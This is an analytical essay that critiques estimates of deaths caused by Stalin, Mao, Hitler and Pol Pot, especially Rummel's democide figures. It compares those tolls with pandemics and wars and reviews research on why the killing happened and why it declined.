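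Rummel then projected the pre-war population to 1965 and compared it with the actual population. He thought the shortfall was large enough to accommodate his total. But Yugoslavia's growth rate was 1.3% a year before the war and about 1.1% in the 1960s. For a population of 16 million, that difference changes the expected 1965 population by about a million, roughly the number of deaths Rummel attributed to Tito. Gaddy and Gargiulo criticise this type of calculation for the same reason. Dulić also concluded that the middle estimates contradicted Rummel's own figures for the population deficit, and called them "much too high".

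Rummel thanked Dulić for his research but rejected his conclusions because Dulić had examined only part of the period. Rummel also argued that critics of his figures should produce better ones. In *A Reply to Rummel*, Dulić (2004) answered that Rummel had avoided the main issue, which was how to judge the reliability of a source. Dulić thought the problem might affect Rummel's other cases, but left open whether correcting it would change the results significantly.

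Dulić has the better argument, because a critic can show that a number has no basis without knowing the right one. Historians also now have better figures for the Soviet Union, and correcting Rummel's estimate changes it by tens of millions.

### Harff's view of the data and the concept

In her 1996 review, Harff wrote that Rummel's figures were almost always "skewed in the direction of the highest guesses". Twenty years later she quoted that judgement but largely defended his data. She argued that nobody can compile exact figures for every country, and that researchers looking for patterns across many regimes do not need them. She credited Rummel with reporting ranges and thought his Cambodian estimates were consistent with those of other scholars. She had herself used figures of 1.9 to 3 million for Cambodia, then lowered them when she read a CIA study that suggested 1.2 to 1.3 million.

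Her defence works for the purpose she describes, because a researcher can overestimate the tolls of both Stalin and Tito and still be right that Stalin killed far more people. But it does not justify quoting the total. The Holocaust historian Yehuda Bauer wrote that lowering Rummel's figures by 10%, 20% or even 30% would not affect Rummel's general conclusions, but going from 42 million deaths under Stalin to 12 million is a reduction of about 70%.

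Harff considers democide a clear concept, and in some cases a more useful one than genocide. She counts about 5.5 million victims of genocide by Nazi Germany and asks whether scholars should ignore the millions whom the regime starved or killed for their politics. For Cambodia, using democide avoids the argument over whether Khmers could commit genocide against other Khmers. But such a broad category will always produce a higher total than genocide alone. She thinks separate data on genocide, politicide, ethnic wars and state terrorism would have been more useful for finding causes.

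### The Black Book and Valentino's range

Another well-known total comes from *The Black Book of Communism*, a collection of studies published in France in 1997. In the introduction, its editor, Stéphane Courtois, wrote that the number of people killed by communist regimes approached 100 million. The figures he listed add up to about 94 million, including 65 million in China, 20 million in the Soviet Union and 2 million in Cambodia.

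Two of the main contributors publicly disagreed with Courtois. Nicolas Werth, who wrote the Soviet chapters, put the Soviet toll at 15 million. Jean-Louis Margolin, who wrote about China, Vietnam and Cambodia, said he had never given the figure of one million deaths that Courtois listed for Vietnam. Both thought Courtois was determined to reach a total of 100 million, and they objected to his comparison of communism with Nazism.

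Accepting both corrections would lower Courtois's total by at most 6 million, to about 88 million. The Chinese figure makes a much larger difference. Margolin's chapter attributes about 20 million deaths to Chinese prisons and camps, compared with a central estimate of 3.1 million. Nobody can settle which is closer to the true number without central police files.

Courtois also attributed 25 million deaths to Nazi Germany. His numbers for Germany, China and the Soviet Union match the three that Caplan adds up to 110 million, so Caplan's total should not be treated as separate confirmation of *The Black Book*. Rummel went higher than both, attributing about 148 million deaths to communist regimes.

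In *Final Solutions* (2004), the political scientist Benjamin Valentino gives a much wider range of 21 to 70 million for the Soviet Union, China and Cambodia. He counts intentional killing, including deaths from hunger or disease that a government deliberately caused. Adding the low ends and the high ends of the broadest totals for the same three countries gives a range of 33 to 70 million. Valentino's low end allows for the view that much of Mao's famine was not intentional.

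### What to write instead of "over 100 million"

A defensible estimate is that Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot caused about 65 million deaths, probably between 50 and 80 million, and that more than half of the victims died in famines. The word "killed" is safer for the 27 million who died by direct violence, in camps or during deportations than for those who died in famines. "Tens of millions" is correct under all three counts.

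Among other totalitarian regimes, Rummel attributed over 4 million deaths to Lenin and about 1.7 million each to communist Vietnam and North Korea, though he put a question mark after the Korean figure. Adding these would raise the central total to about 71 million, still short of 100 million. Clare's more cautious phrase, "tens of millions, and perhaps over 100 million", is easier to defend, but reaching 100 million would still require estimates near or above the top of the plausible ranges.

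A total for all twentieth-century governments differs from a total for totalitarian regimes because it must also include several regimes that were not totalitarian or whose status is disputed.

| Regime | Rummel's estimate (millions) | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Imperial Japan | nearly 4 under Tojo | Tojo became prime minister in 1941, so this omits earlier killings such as the Nanjing massacre of 1937 |
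| Nationalist China | over 10 | Many reports came from political enemies, and the total depends on whether conscripts who died of hunger or disease count |
| Colonial states | 50 | A single rough guess, prompted by the Congo, where much of the death toll dates from before 1900 |

Adding Japan and Nationalist China would bring the total to about 85 million. Rummel's estimates for the remaining governments add roughly another 23 million, excluding his revised figure of 50 million for colonial rule. The century's governments may therefore have killed over 100 million people, but this total includes deaths under Nationalist China, Ottoman Turkey, Pakistan and several democracies. It also relies on Rummel for about 44 million of the deaths, and his figures tend to be too high where the records are poor.

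## Comparing the totals with pandemics and wars

The influenza pandemic of 1918–20 killed about 50 million people by the best-known estimate, and the Second World War killed about 60 million. Each figure is higher than the central estimate for any one of the four regimes and fairly close to the 64 million for all four together. Rummel nevertheless wrote in The Wall Street Journal (1986) that "absolutism, not war, is mankind's deadliest scourge of all". Smallpox probably killed more than four times as many people in the twentieth century as the four regimes did.

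### Death tolls of pandemics

Estimates of the 1918 influenza toll have mostly risen over time. In the 1920s Edwin Jordan calculated 21.5 million deaths. In 1991 David Patterson and Gerald Pyle gave a range of 24.7 to 39.3 million and preferred 30 million. In 2002 Johnson and Mueller collected newer national studies in *Updating the Accounts* and estimated about 50 million, but said the real number might be twice as high.

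The 100 million figure is an allowance for unrecorded deaths, and even the 50 million figure exceeds the listed deaths. The totals for Africa, the Americas, Asia and Europe add up to 32 to 42 million, and Oceania had too few people to make up the difference. There was good reason to allow for missing deaths, since many of the national figures cover only the worst wave or only part of the population.

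The lowest modern estimate of deaths in the 1918 influenza pandemic is 17.4 million, which Spreeuwenberg and colleagues published in 2018. They considered any total above 25 million unrealistic, judging by death rates in British India and in countries with good registers. Much of the disagreement concerns India, where Johnson and Mueller list 18.5 million deaths, more than Spreeuwenberg and colleagues estimate for the whole world. Our World in Data calculates that 17.4 million deaths would be almost 1% of a world population of 1.8 billion, while 50 million would be 2.7% and 100 million would be 5.4%.

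Estimates can differ widely even for a country with a working registration system. Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, notes that estimates from Japanese death records range from 257,000 to 481,000 deaths. He instead used population counts for each prefecture and calculated a loss of about 2 million people. His figure may include missing births, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

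The World Health Organization's *World Health Statistics 2026* gives 22.1 million excess deaths for the COVID-19 pandemic from 2020 to 2023. Governments reported only 7.0 million deaths from the disease. The worst year was 2021, with 10.4 million excess deaths.

The Global Burden of Disease study, a large research collaboration, independently estimated the toll at 15.9 million for 2020 and 2021 alone. WHO's percentages imply about 14 million for those two years, so the two sources roughly agree. However, the study has since adopted a new model, and *Global age-sex-specific all-cause mortality and life expectancy estimates for 204 countries* (GBD 2023 Demographics Collaborators, 2025) states that the new results supersede the earlier ones. All these figures depend heavily on modelling. WHO's *Global health gains face threat of reversal* (2026) acknowledges that about half of all countries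 have poor mortality data or none.

AIDS has killed 44.2 million people (range 33.8 to 61.1 million) since the epidemic began, according to UNAIDS's *Global HIV & AIDS statistics* (2026). It killed about 570,000 in 2025.

The usual estimate is that smallpox killed 300 million people in the twentieth century, up to the last natural case in 1977. This is a rough extrapolation, because health officials never saw most cases. In 1967, when WHO stepped up its eradication campaign, countries reported about 130,000 cases, while WHO estimated that there had been 10 to 15 million. Smallpox was also constantly present in much of the world, which makes it a poor comparison with a single outbreak such as a pandemic, but a fair one for a claim about the century's deadliest scourge.

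The Black Death reached Europe in the late 1340s. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) uses the traditional estimate that it killed a third of Europe's people, or about 27 million out of about 80 million. The historian Ole Benedictow argues for 60%, or about 50 million. Parish, tax and manorial records cover only some places, and worldwide totals that include Asia and the Middle East are little more than guesses.

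### Death tolls of wars

A war's death toll depends on whether it includes only battle deaths. Rummel gives 9 million battle deaths for the First World War. Counting civilians who died of hunger, disease or massacre raises the total to roughly 15 to 20 million. For the Second World War, he gives 15 million deaths in battle and military action, and notes that most estimates of the full toll are between 40 and 60 million. Some later counts exceed 70 million, partly because they include more deaths in China.

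The Taiping war of 1850–64, between China's Qing dynasty and a religious movement that had set up a rival state, had the earlier death toll closest to those of the regimes. Historians usually estimate that it killed 20 to 30 million people, most of them through hunger and disease. Some reconstructions go above 70 million, but they compare population figures from before and after the war, the method that misled historians about the An Lushan rebellion.

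*20th Century Democide* gives a total of almost 38.5 million battle deaths for all international and civil wars from 1900 to 1987. Rummel took the figures up to 1980 from a compilation by the political scientists Melvin Small and David Singer and estimated the rest himself.

### How the ranking changes with the measure

The table ranks the events by total deaths, and the regimes' figures include deaths from famine. The share is the number of deaths divided by the number of people who were alive at the start of the event or born during it.

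| | Deaths (millions) | Share of population exposed | Deaths per year (millions) | Duration (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox, 1900–77 | about 300 | 4% | 3.8 | 78 |
| Second World War | 60 (40–80) | 2% | 10 | 6 |
| Influenza, 1918–20 | 50 (17–100) | 3% | 25 | 2 |
| AIDS, 1981–2025 | 44 (34–61) | 0.4% | 1.0 | 45 |
| All battle deaths, 1900–87 | 38.5 | 0.4% | 0.4 | 88 |
| Black Death in Europe | 27–50 | 33–60% | 4–7 | 7 |
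| **China under Mao** | 35 (22–52) | 3% | 1.3 | 27 |
| Taiping war | 25 (20–30) | 4% | 1.8 | 14 |
| COVID-19, 2020–23 | 22 | 0.3% | 5.5 | 4 |
| First World War | 17 (15–20) | 1% | 4 | 4 |
| **Nazi Germany** | 15 (12–18.5) | 6% | 1.2 | 12 |
| **Soviet Union under Stalin** | 12 (9.5–15) | 4% | 0.5 | 24 |
| **Democratic Kampuchea** | 1.9 (1.2–2.8) | 21% | 0.5 | 4 |

The shares are rough. They assume that about 300 million people lived under Stalin at some time, 1.15 billion under Mao, and 250 million in Germany and the countries it occupied. The shares for the world wars, battle deaths and the pandemics other than the Black Death are of the world's population, and the share for the Taiping war is of China's.

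Democratic Kampuchea ranks last by total deaths but second by share, behind only the Black Death. Rummel puts its share higher, at 31%. By deaths per year, Democratic Kampuchea is near the bottom, level with the Soviet Union, and influenza ranks first. The Second World War ranks second by total deaths but is in the lower half of the list by share.

Measuring deaths as a share of population makes the regimes look deadlier relative to pandemics, because it divides the regimes' victims by the people they ruled and a pandemic's victims by the world's population. A pandemic's share is much higher in the places it hit hardest. By Johnson and Mueller's figures, influenza killed 6% of India's population, a larger share than Stalin's government killed in the Soviet Union. In Western Samoa it killed more than a fifth of the inhabitants, about the same share as the Khmer Rouge killed in Cambodia. Johnson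 and Mueller's figures for Cameroon imply that 45% of the population died, but a loss that large is hard to believe, and the population figure dates from 1921.

The death rate for AIDS depends even more on who counts as "exposed". The disease has killed 0.4% of everyone who has lived since 1981, but 48% of the 92 million people who have acquired HIV.

Comparing average deaths per year makes pandemics look deadlier than regimes, because a regime's average includes quiet years as well as terrible ones. Mao ruled for 27 years, but about 30 million people died in the four worst years of the famine, or 7.5 million a year. That is higher than COVID-19's average annual toll but lower than its toll in 2021. During the three worst months of Operation Reinhard, the Germans killed Jews at a rate equivalent to more than 5 million a year.

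Influenza also killed faster at its peak than on average. *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza* notes that most of the deaths came within four months in the autumn of 1918. If the total was 50 million, more than 6 million people a month died in that period. Even with the lowest estimate, 17.4 million, more than 2 million died each month. None of the four regimes is known to have caused deaths that quickly.

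A long-lasting regime can reach a high total even if it kills slowly. Stalin's government caused about half a million deaths a year, as many as the Khmer Rouge, but for 24 years instead of four.

### Double counting and uneven comparisons

The Second World War's 60 million dead include nearly all of the 15 million people in the German total, so a comparison of the four regimes with the war has to count those deaths on one side only. Counting them as victims of the Nazi regime leaves about 45 million deaths for the war, while counting them as war deaths leaves about 49 million for the four regimes.

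Rummel complained that most totals for the war confuse battle deaths with murder, but his own division of the toll goes too far the other way. He lists about 46 million wartime democide deaths: 20 million by the Nazis, 13 million by Stalin, almost 6 million each by Japan and Nationalist China, and about 1.5 million by others. Adding the 15 million deaths in battle brings the sum to about 61 million. A total of 60 million would then include almost nobody who died of hunger, disease or crossfire without being murdered. Rummel's wartime figure for Stalin is also higher than the central estimate for Stalin's entire rule.

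The death toll of the 1918 influenza pandemic also overlaps with the military death toll of the First World War, because soldiers who died of the disease can appear in both.

Another mistake is to compare the combined deaths under several regimes with those from a single epidemic. The four regimes' 64 million deaths exceed the 50 million from influenza, but they occurred over half a century in largely unconnected countries. If the regimes' deaths are combined, those from pandemics should be too. Influenza in 1918–20, AIDS and COVID-19 killed about 116 million people, or about 84 million using the lowest influenza estimate. Smallpox would add about 300 million to either total.

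The choice of estimates can also determine whether the four regimes or the influenza pandemic appears deadlier. If the regimes killed 50 million people, the bottom of their range, and influenza killed 100 million, the pandemic was twice as deadly. If the regimes killed 82 million, the top of their range, and influenza killed 17.4 million, the regimes were almost five times as deadly.

Published comparisons often use one end of a range without explaining why. In a textbook chapter about AI risks, Grey and Segerie give 50 to 100 million deaths for influenza and omit the lower estimates. Johnson (2003), in *Measuring a pandemic*, calls the pandemic one of the three largest mortality events in history, with the Black Death and the sixth-century plague of Justinian. At 50 million deaths, however, it would rank below the Second World War. Chandra writes that influenza killed 25 to 100 million people,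 more than both world wars combined. The wars killed about 77 million people in total, so this is true only near the top of Chandra's range. The lower figure exceeds only the wars' 24 million battle deaths.

Rummel made a similar comparison in 1986, estimating that the Khmer Rouge had killed two million people, 64% more than the 1.2 million who died in the Vietnam War. The central estimate of 1.9 million would still be 56% more. But in 1995 Vietnam's government put the war's toll at about 3 million, two million of them civilians. If that figure is closer to the truth, the war killed more people than the Khmer Rouge did, though over a much longer period and in a much larger population.

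### Did democide kill six times as many people as combat?

Rummel claims on the index page of his website, *20th Century Democide*, that democide killed six times as many people as combat in all the century's foreign and internal wars. The ratio uses his final total of 262 million democide deaths, which implies about 44 million combat deaths.

Rummel's 1994 democide total of 169 million was a little over four times the 38.5 million battle deaths. The ratio rose later because he added deaths from Mao's famine and colonial rule, while his count of battle deaths hardly changed.

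The same ratio also appears with different figures. History of Information's *"Death by Government" 1900-1987 = 212 Million* compares 212 million victims of democide with 34 million war deaths. The 212 million is Rummel's total after he added Mao's famine but before he added the colonies. The 34 million probably covers only international wars. Rummel preferred that comparison, and his combined total of 203 million deaths from war and democide fits 34 million battle deaths better than 38.5 million.

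He left out civil wars on the grounds that totalitarian governments crush their opponents before they can take up arms, so few of their subjects die in civil wars. This may be a good reason when comparing types of government, but it is a poor one when comparing democide with war, because people killed in a civil war also died in combat, and excluding them raises the ratio of democide to war deaths.

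The table divides several totals by the 38.5 million battle deaths.

| Deaths counted | Millions | Ratio to battle deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Rummel's final total for all governments | 262 | 6.8 |
| Rummel's 1994 total for all governments | 169 | 4.4 |
| All governments, with central estimates for the four regimes | 108 | 2.8 |
| Four regimes, with famine | 64 | 1.7 |
| Four regimes, direct killing plus camps and deportations | 27 | 0.7 |
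| Four regimes, direct killing only | 16 | 0.4 |

A ratio of six would require 231 million deaths, more than twice the 108 million in the third row. Even that row relies on Rummel's figures for the other governments, though it leaves out colonial rule. Adding his 50 million deaths for the colonies would raise the ratio to about four. Using only the 34 million battle deaths in international wars would raise the third row's ratio from 2.8 to 3.2.

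Rummel's 1986 article contains a narrower version of the claim. He attributed 84.5 million deaths to the Soviet Union and Mao's China, about three and a half times the 24 million battle deaths of both world wars. The central estimates for Stalin and Mao total 47 million, about twice the battle deaths. Without famine deaths, they total 12.7 million, about half the battle deaths. Rummel's Soviet figure also includes the years under Lenin, from 1918, but these account for only a small part of the difference.

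All these ratios compare a broad count of deaths with a narrow one. Democide includes people who starve after officials take their grain, but battle deaths exclude people who starve because an army has burned their fields. A more even comparison would include hunger and disease on both sides. The two world wars killed about 77 million people, or about 62 million without the victims of Nazi Germany. The second figure is almost the same as the 64 million deaths under the four regimes. If only deaths from direct violence are counted on both sides, combat killed more than twice as many people as the four regimes did.

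### Which claim survives

Each of the four regimes, including Democratic Kampuchea, which had the smallest death toll, killed more people than most pandemics and most wars. This is a low threshold, because the influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 each killed roughly one to four million people, the one in 2009 probably killed a few hundred thousand, and most wars kill far fewer than a million.

None of the regimes clearly killed more people than the deadliest pandemics and wars. Mao's China comes closest. Its 35 million deaths are fewer than the 50 million usually given for the 1918 influenza pandemic but twice the lowest estimate, so it is uncertain which killed more. The totals are this close only if deaths from the famine are included. In China, 8.7 million people died by direct violence or in camps, fewer than the 10.4 million excess deaths from COVID-19 in 2021 alone.

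The four regimes together did cause more deaths than all the century's battles, even at the low end of their combined range, 50 million. That comparison also depends on counting famine deaths. Without them, the range is 22 to 32 million, below every estimate of battle deaths.

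## Why these regimes killed so many and why the killing fell

The death tolls under Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot indicate what to expect from future tyrannies only if the causes of the killing are likely to recur. Scholars have blamed unchecked power, ideology, war, poor information about enemies and the lack of a free press. The statistical evidence is strongest for unchecked power, but most rulers who had it killed far fewer people than these four. The killing also fell sharply in the Soviet Union and China while the same party stayed in power.

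### Rummel's test of whether power kills

Rummel argues in *Democracy, Power, And Democide* that rulers are most likely to commit democide where they can command everything and act arbitrarily. Courts, newspapers and opposition parties can stop a democratic government from killing its citizens. A totalitarian government has removed these obstacles. Its leaders also fear plots, because anyone who overthrew them would probably kill them.

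To test this, Rummel scored regimes from 0 to 9 on how totalitarian they were, and again on how democratic they were. He measured a regime's power by adding 9 to its totalitarian score and subtracting its democratic score, which gives a range of 0 to 18. He compared this measure with the number of people each regime killed between 1900 and 1987, on a logarithmic scale where each tenfold increase in deaths counts as one step.

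The correlation between power and the killing of a regime's own people was 0.55, so power alone accounts for about 30% of the variation. In a regression on 214 regimes, six measures, including power, war and rebellion, explained almost three-quarters of the variation in total democide. The most significant was the square of the power score, which is consistent with killing rising more steeply as regimes approach totalitarianism. *Statistics of Democide*, Rummel's book of data and methods, includes a graph of the same pattern. Ethnic diversity, education and economic development did not account for it.

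Rummel overestimated the tolls of the most powerful regimes, but this has a limited effect on the result because the scale is logarithmic. A toll of 1,000 deaths scores 3 and one of 10 million scores 7, so reducing Stalin's toll from 42 million to 12 million lowers his score by only about half a point.

A bigger problem is that Rummel added up each regime's victims over its whole time in power, so his figures cannot show whether rulers killed because they had absolute power or gained it by killing. Stalin did some of both. Rummel also found that regime type did not significantly explain the killing of foreigners, which depended more on war and national power. Most of Hitler's victims were foreigners, so the thesis explains the German toll less well than the Soviet or Chinese one.

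Rummel did test his basic thesis, although Harff wrote in 2017 that, as far as she knew, he never had. Her main objection, that power is "a permissive condition, not a root cause of mass violence", still stands. Saudi Arabia is one of the world's most authoritarian states, yet its executions number only in the hundreds. Sri Lanka was a democracy when its forces killed 13,000 to 30,000 suspected supporters of a Marxist rebellion in 1989–90.

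### Which crises lead to genocide

In *No Lessons Learned from the Holocaust*, Harff (2003) looked for the conditions that turn a political crisis into genocide or politicide. She studied 126 civil wars and regime collapses that began between 1955 and 1997, and compared the 35 that were followed by mass murder with the 91 that were not. She used conditions in each country a year before the killing started.

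Her results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and an odds ratio of 2 means that a condition doubles the odds.

| Condition during a crisis | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| The government is an autocracy | 3.5 |
| The country has had an earlier genocide or politicide since 1955 | 3.4 |
| The country trades little with others | 2.6 |
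| The ruling elite comes from an ethnic minority | 2.6 |
| The elite holds an ideology that justifies persecuting some category of people | 2.6 |
| The previous 15 years saw a lot of war and upheaval | 1.7 |

The chance of genocide or politicide was 2.8% in a crisis with none of these conditions. Autocracy alone raised it to about 9%, and all six conditions together to 90%, with a 95% interval of 66% to 98%. The comparison excludes peaceful countries because all but one of the 37 episodes on Harff's full list took place during or just after an upheaval.

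Harff's model correctly identified 26 of the 35 crises that led to mass murder and 66 of the 91 that did not. It gave 25 false alarms, nearly as many as its correct warnings, even though she tested it on the same cases she had used to build it. Hazlett (2011), in *New Lessons Learned*, tested the model on a further decade of data and concluded that it gave no usable forecast without adjustments. He also cast doubt on two of its conditions, earlier genocide and a minority elite.

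Of the four regimes, only Democratic Kampuchea falls entirely within Harff's data. China appears twice, for killings in 1959 that she puts at 65,000 and for the Cultural Revolution. Her data omit China's famine, the largest single item in the four regimes' combined death toll, because Mao did not aim it at a particular group. Her results therefore cannot explain those deaths.

Harff's findings support the view that ideology mattered. She attributes the worst tolls, including those of all four regimes, to attempts to remake society according to a doctrine. An ideology can also lead a regime to kill people who pose no threat to it, such as the Chams in Cambodia. But rulers with such ideologies are more often autocrats, and 35 cases are too few to separate the effect of ideology precisely from that of autocracy.

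### War, rebellion and income

War gives governments another reason to kill civilians. *Draining the Sea* (Valentino, Huth and Balch-Lindsay, 2004) examined 147 wars from 1945 to 2000 and found mass killing significantly more likely when a government was fighting guerrillas. Guerrillas are hard to defeat in battle and depend on villagers for food and shelter, so some armies attack the villagers instead. The risk was much higher where the guerrillas had strong local support or seriously threatened the regime.

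Threats to the rulers seem to have a similar effect. *Preventing Mass Killings* (Perkoski and Chenoweth, 2017) defines a mass killing as 1,000 or more civilian deaths and finds that mass killings occurred in just under half of popular uprisings that made maximal demands on the state. They were less likely when the protesters were nonviolent, which Perkoski and Chenoweth attribute to the smaller physical danger to members of the regime.

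This explains the German massacres in areas with partisans, but not much of the killing by Stalin, Mao or Pol Pot. None of them faced a major guerrilla war during his deadliest years. Stalin did fear an invasion in 1937, and some historians think he wanted to remove potential traitors before it came.

Easterly, Gatti and Kurlat (2006), in *Development, Democracy and Mass Killings*, used a longer record, from 1820 to 1998. They found that middle-income countries were at greater risk of mass killings than richer or poorer ones, and that the most democratic countries were at lower risk. The relationship with democracy was nonlinear, so a small step away from dictatorship did not necessarily make a mass killing less likely. In the twentieth century, however, improvements in democracy were associated with fewer victims per episode.

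The pattern in income may exist because development gives a state the railways, weapons and officials it needs to kill on a large scale, while further development makes violence more costly to the economy. The four regimes don't fit this neatly, since Germany was one of the richest countries in the world in the 1930s and China was one of the poorest in the 1950s.

### Four extreme cases among many autocracies

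Studying only Stalin, Mao, Hitler and Pol Pot cannot show how often a dictatorship becomes that deadly, because they were chosen for how many people they killed. Rummel counted 432 state regimes between 1900 and 1987 and found estimates of democide for only 141. Some of the others may have killed people without anyone recording it, but they are unlikely to have hidden millions of deaths. Rummel attributed a million or more deaths each to only about 15 regimes and groups.

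Death tolls vary widely even among the worst episodes. Harff lists estimates for 37 genocides and politicides that began between 1955 and 1998. If we take the midpoint wherever she gives a range, the median toll is about 60,000 and the average is about 380,000. The average is much higher because four episodes, in Cambodia, Pakistan, Sudan and Afghanistan, account for about three-fifths of the deaths.

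The expected death toll of a future tyranny is higher than the median case suggests, because a rare catastrophe can kill more people than all the ordinary cases together. But multiplying the toll of Mao's China by the chance of a new dictatorship overestimates it, because most dictatorships kill far fewer people than Mao's did.

Comparing only totalitarian regimes would be fairer to Rummel's thesis, but the comparison would still include governments that killed far fewer people. Harff classes East Germany as having a strict Marxist-Leninist ideology throughout its history, yet its border guards and courts killed hundreds of people. It was under Soviet control, though, and was founded only four years before Stalin died, so it doesn't show what an independent totalitarian state would have done.

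### Killing by category

Some of the killing can be explained without assuming that the ruler was mad or hated his victims. Gregory, Schröder and Sonin (2007) point out in *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* that a democratic politician has to adapt to the voters, while a dictator can remove the people who oppose him. But he has difficulty finding them because people who live under a dictatorship hide their opinions.

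*Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill people who are not his enemies. He cannot tell who is disloyal, but he can identify former landowners, members of minorities and people with relatives abroad. If enemies are common enough in one of these groups, he gains by attacking everyone in it.

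Suppose, using invented figures, that 6,000 of 100,000 former landowners are real enemies of a dictator. He loses a worker with every person he kills, but he thinks a surviving enemy would do him 20 times as much harm as losing a worker. By that reckoning, he gains by killing any group in which more than 5% are enemies. Because 6% of the landowners are enemies, he has all 100,000 shot, including 94,000 harmless people. If informers could narrow the suspects to 10,000 people, including all 6,000 enemies, he would kill 4,000 harmless people instead.

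The model fits Stalin's Order 00447, which set quotas for broad categories of suspects. It also helps explain why the police did not correct their errors, since an officer who released innocent people would have missed his quota. VoxEU's *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, a summary of the research, explains that Soviet leaders judged the secret police by whether they fulfilled their "limits", much as they judged factory managers by whether they fulfilled the economic plan.

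Gregory and his co-authors compare the model with Stalin's three main campaigns of repression, using Soviet archival files. This is a limited test, since all three took place under one dictator and other explanations also predict many innocent victims. The model applies reasonably well to the "new people" in Cambodia, whom the Khmer Rouge suspected because they came from the cities. It does not apply to the Holocaust. The Nazis killed Jewish children knowing that they were not plotting against them, so better information would not have saved the children.

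### Famine and the free press

More than half of the deaths under the four regimes came from famine, which needs a separate explanation. The best-known is from the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that no substantial famine has ever occurred in an independent, democratic country with a relatively free press. *Rudy Rummel* (Gleditsch, 2017) reports that Rummel also came to believe that democratic freedom prevents famines.

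Sen gives two reasons: newspapers report that people are starving, and elections give the government a motive to act. Famines are usually cheap to prevent, because they affect a small part of the population and the state can save most of the victims by giving them food or paid work. When drought struck the Indian state of Maharashtra in the early 1970s, the government employed several million people on public works, and no major famine followed. India's last great famine killed two to three million people in Bengal in 1943, when Britain still ruled the country.

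China lacked two safeguards against famine, a free press and an opposition party. Newspapers printed officials' false harvest figures, and no rival party could use the hunger against Mao. A free press would have made it much harder for the state to keep taking so much grain for three years.

Critics have found possible exceptions to Sen's rule, such as Bihar in India in 1966–67 and Niger in 2005. Whether they count depends on how one defines a famine and a functioning democracy, and loose definitions can protect the rule from any counterexample. But nobody has found a famine on the scale of China's in a democracy, so the weaker claim that democracies avoid the largest famines is hard to dispute.

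Sen also thought that democracy had failed to prevent less visible deaths. In *Hunger and Public Action* (1989), he and the economist Jean Drèze compared India's normal death rate of 12 per 1,000 with China's rate of 7. For India's population of 781 million in 1986, the difference comes to 3.9 million deaths a year. At that rate, India lost more people this way every eight years than China lost in the famine.

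These deaths are not democide, since they came from poverty and poor health care rather than from a policy that Indian officials knew to be lethal. The comparison is still a good reason not to judge a political system only by how many people it killed. But it does not show that China needed a dictatorship to reduce mortality, because the Indian state of Kerala achieved similarly low death rates under elected governments.

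### How the killing ended

In the Soviet Union, the killing fell in stages, and the largest fall came while Stalin was alive. He ended the mass operations of the Great Terror in November 1938. The police shot about 2,600 people in 1939, compared with nearly 700,000 in the previous two years. The last great famine ended in 1947.

Stalin's death in March 1953 removed the person most likely to start another campaign. Within weeks, his successors began to release 1.2 million prisoners under an amnesty. In December they executed Lavrenty Beria, the head of the secret police, but after that they mostly stopped killing their rivals. When Nikita Khrushchev defeated a group of senior opponents in 1957, they lost their posts but were not killed, and when his own colleagues removed him in 1964, he retired on a pension. Stalin's successors had all lived in fear of him and had good reason not to want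 another ruler like him. They still used force against the public, however. In 1962, troops killed 26 people while suppressing a strike in the city of Novocherkassk, and the courts had seven more executed.

In China, too, most of the deaths came well before Mao died. The government ended the famine by 1962 because the rural economy had collapsed and Mao's colleagues pressed for a retreat. The killings of the Cultural Revolution had largely ended by 1971. After Mao's death in 1976, Deng Xiaoping, who had lost office twice in purges, let people return to "relatively normal lives", as Caplan puts it on Econlib (2005). Rummel's figures, which tend to be high, average about 1.3 million deaths a year for 1949–75, excluding the famine, and under 100,000 a year for 1976–87. The Party could still kill when it felt threatened, and in June 1989 the army shot hundreds, possibly thousands, of protesters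 in Beijing.

Nazi Germany and Democratic Kampuchea showed no such decline, and only military defeat ended their killing. The Germans killed fewer Jews after 1942 mainly because few were left within reach, and guards were still shooting prisoners on forced marches in the spring of 1945. Public opinion did occasionally restrain the Nazi regime. In August 1941, after protests from churchmen and relatives, Hitler halted the gassing of psychiatric patients in Germany, although doctors went on killing patients less openly.

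In Cambodia, the purges worsened in 1977 and 1978. The Khmer Rouge also raided villages across the border in Vietnam, which invaded in December 1978 and took Phnom Penh two weeks later. Both regimes therefore brought about their own defeat by attacking stronger enemies. Nobody knows whether the killing would have slowed if they had stayed in power.

Caplan asks whether totalitarian regimes were short-lived by nature or by luck, and a similar question applies to the decline in killing. The Soviet and Chinese cases suggest that a regime kills most while it is remaking society and less once it has destroyed its opponents or exhausted its resources. But this pattern comes from two countries, and both changed leaders before the decline became lasting.

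### Fear and manipulation in recent autocracies

Most recent dictators have killed fewer people than those of the mid-twentieth century. In *Spin Dictators* (2022), the economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman attribute this to a change of method. Many autocrats now try to keep power by convincing people that they are competent, rather than by terrifying them. They control most of the media, hold elections they are sure to win, and harass critics with lawsuits and tax inspections. Guriev and Treisman think open violence now does more economic damage, because modern economies depend on educated workers and foreign trade.

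Sergei Guriev and Daniel Treisman classified autocrats who held power for at least five years by whether they ruled mainly by fear, mainly by manipulation or by a mixture of the two. They used measures such as political killings, political prisoners and the treatment of the opposition. Of the autocrats who took office in the 1970s, about 60% ruled mainly by fear and 13% mainly by manipulation. Of those who took office in the 2000s, fewer than 10% ruled mainly by fear and 53% mainly by manipulation.

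There are several reasons for caution. Each ruler counts once, so the leader of a small country has the same weight as Xi Jinping, whose government has detained around a million Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang. Guriev and Treisman themselves think Xi has updated the old methods of fear. Rulers can also return to violence, as Vladimir Putin did when he jailed opponents of the war in Ukraine after 2022. And guerrilla wars became fewer after the Cold War, which would have reduced mass killing even if dictators had not changed their methods.

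The best current figures on deliberate attacks on civilians come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program in Sweden, whose series starts in 1989. It counts civilians deliberately killed by any government or organised armed group that kills at least 25 of them in a year. The worst year by far was 1994, because of the genocide in Rwanda. For 2024, the programme counted about 13,900 deaths, almost a third more than in 2023 and roughly as many as the Soviet police shot in ten days at the height of the Great Terror. The 2024 figure includes people killed by rebels and groups such as Islamic State as well as by governments.

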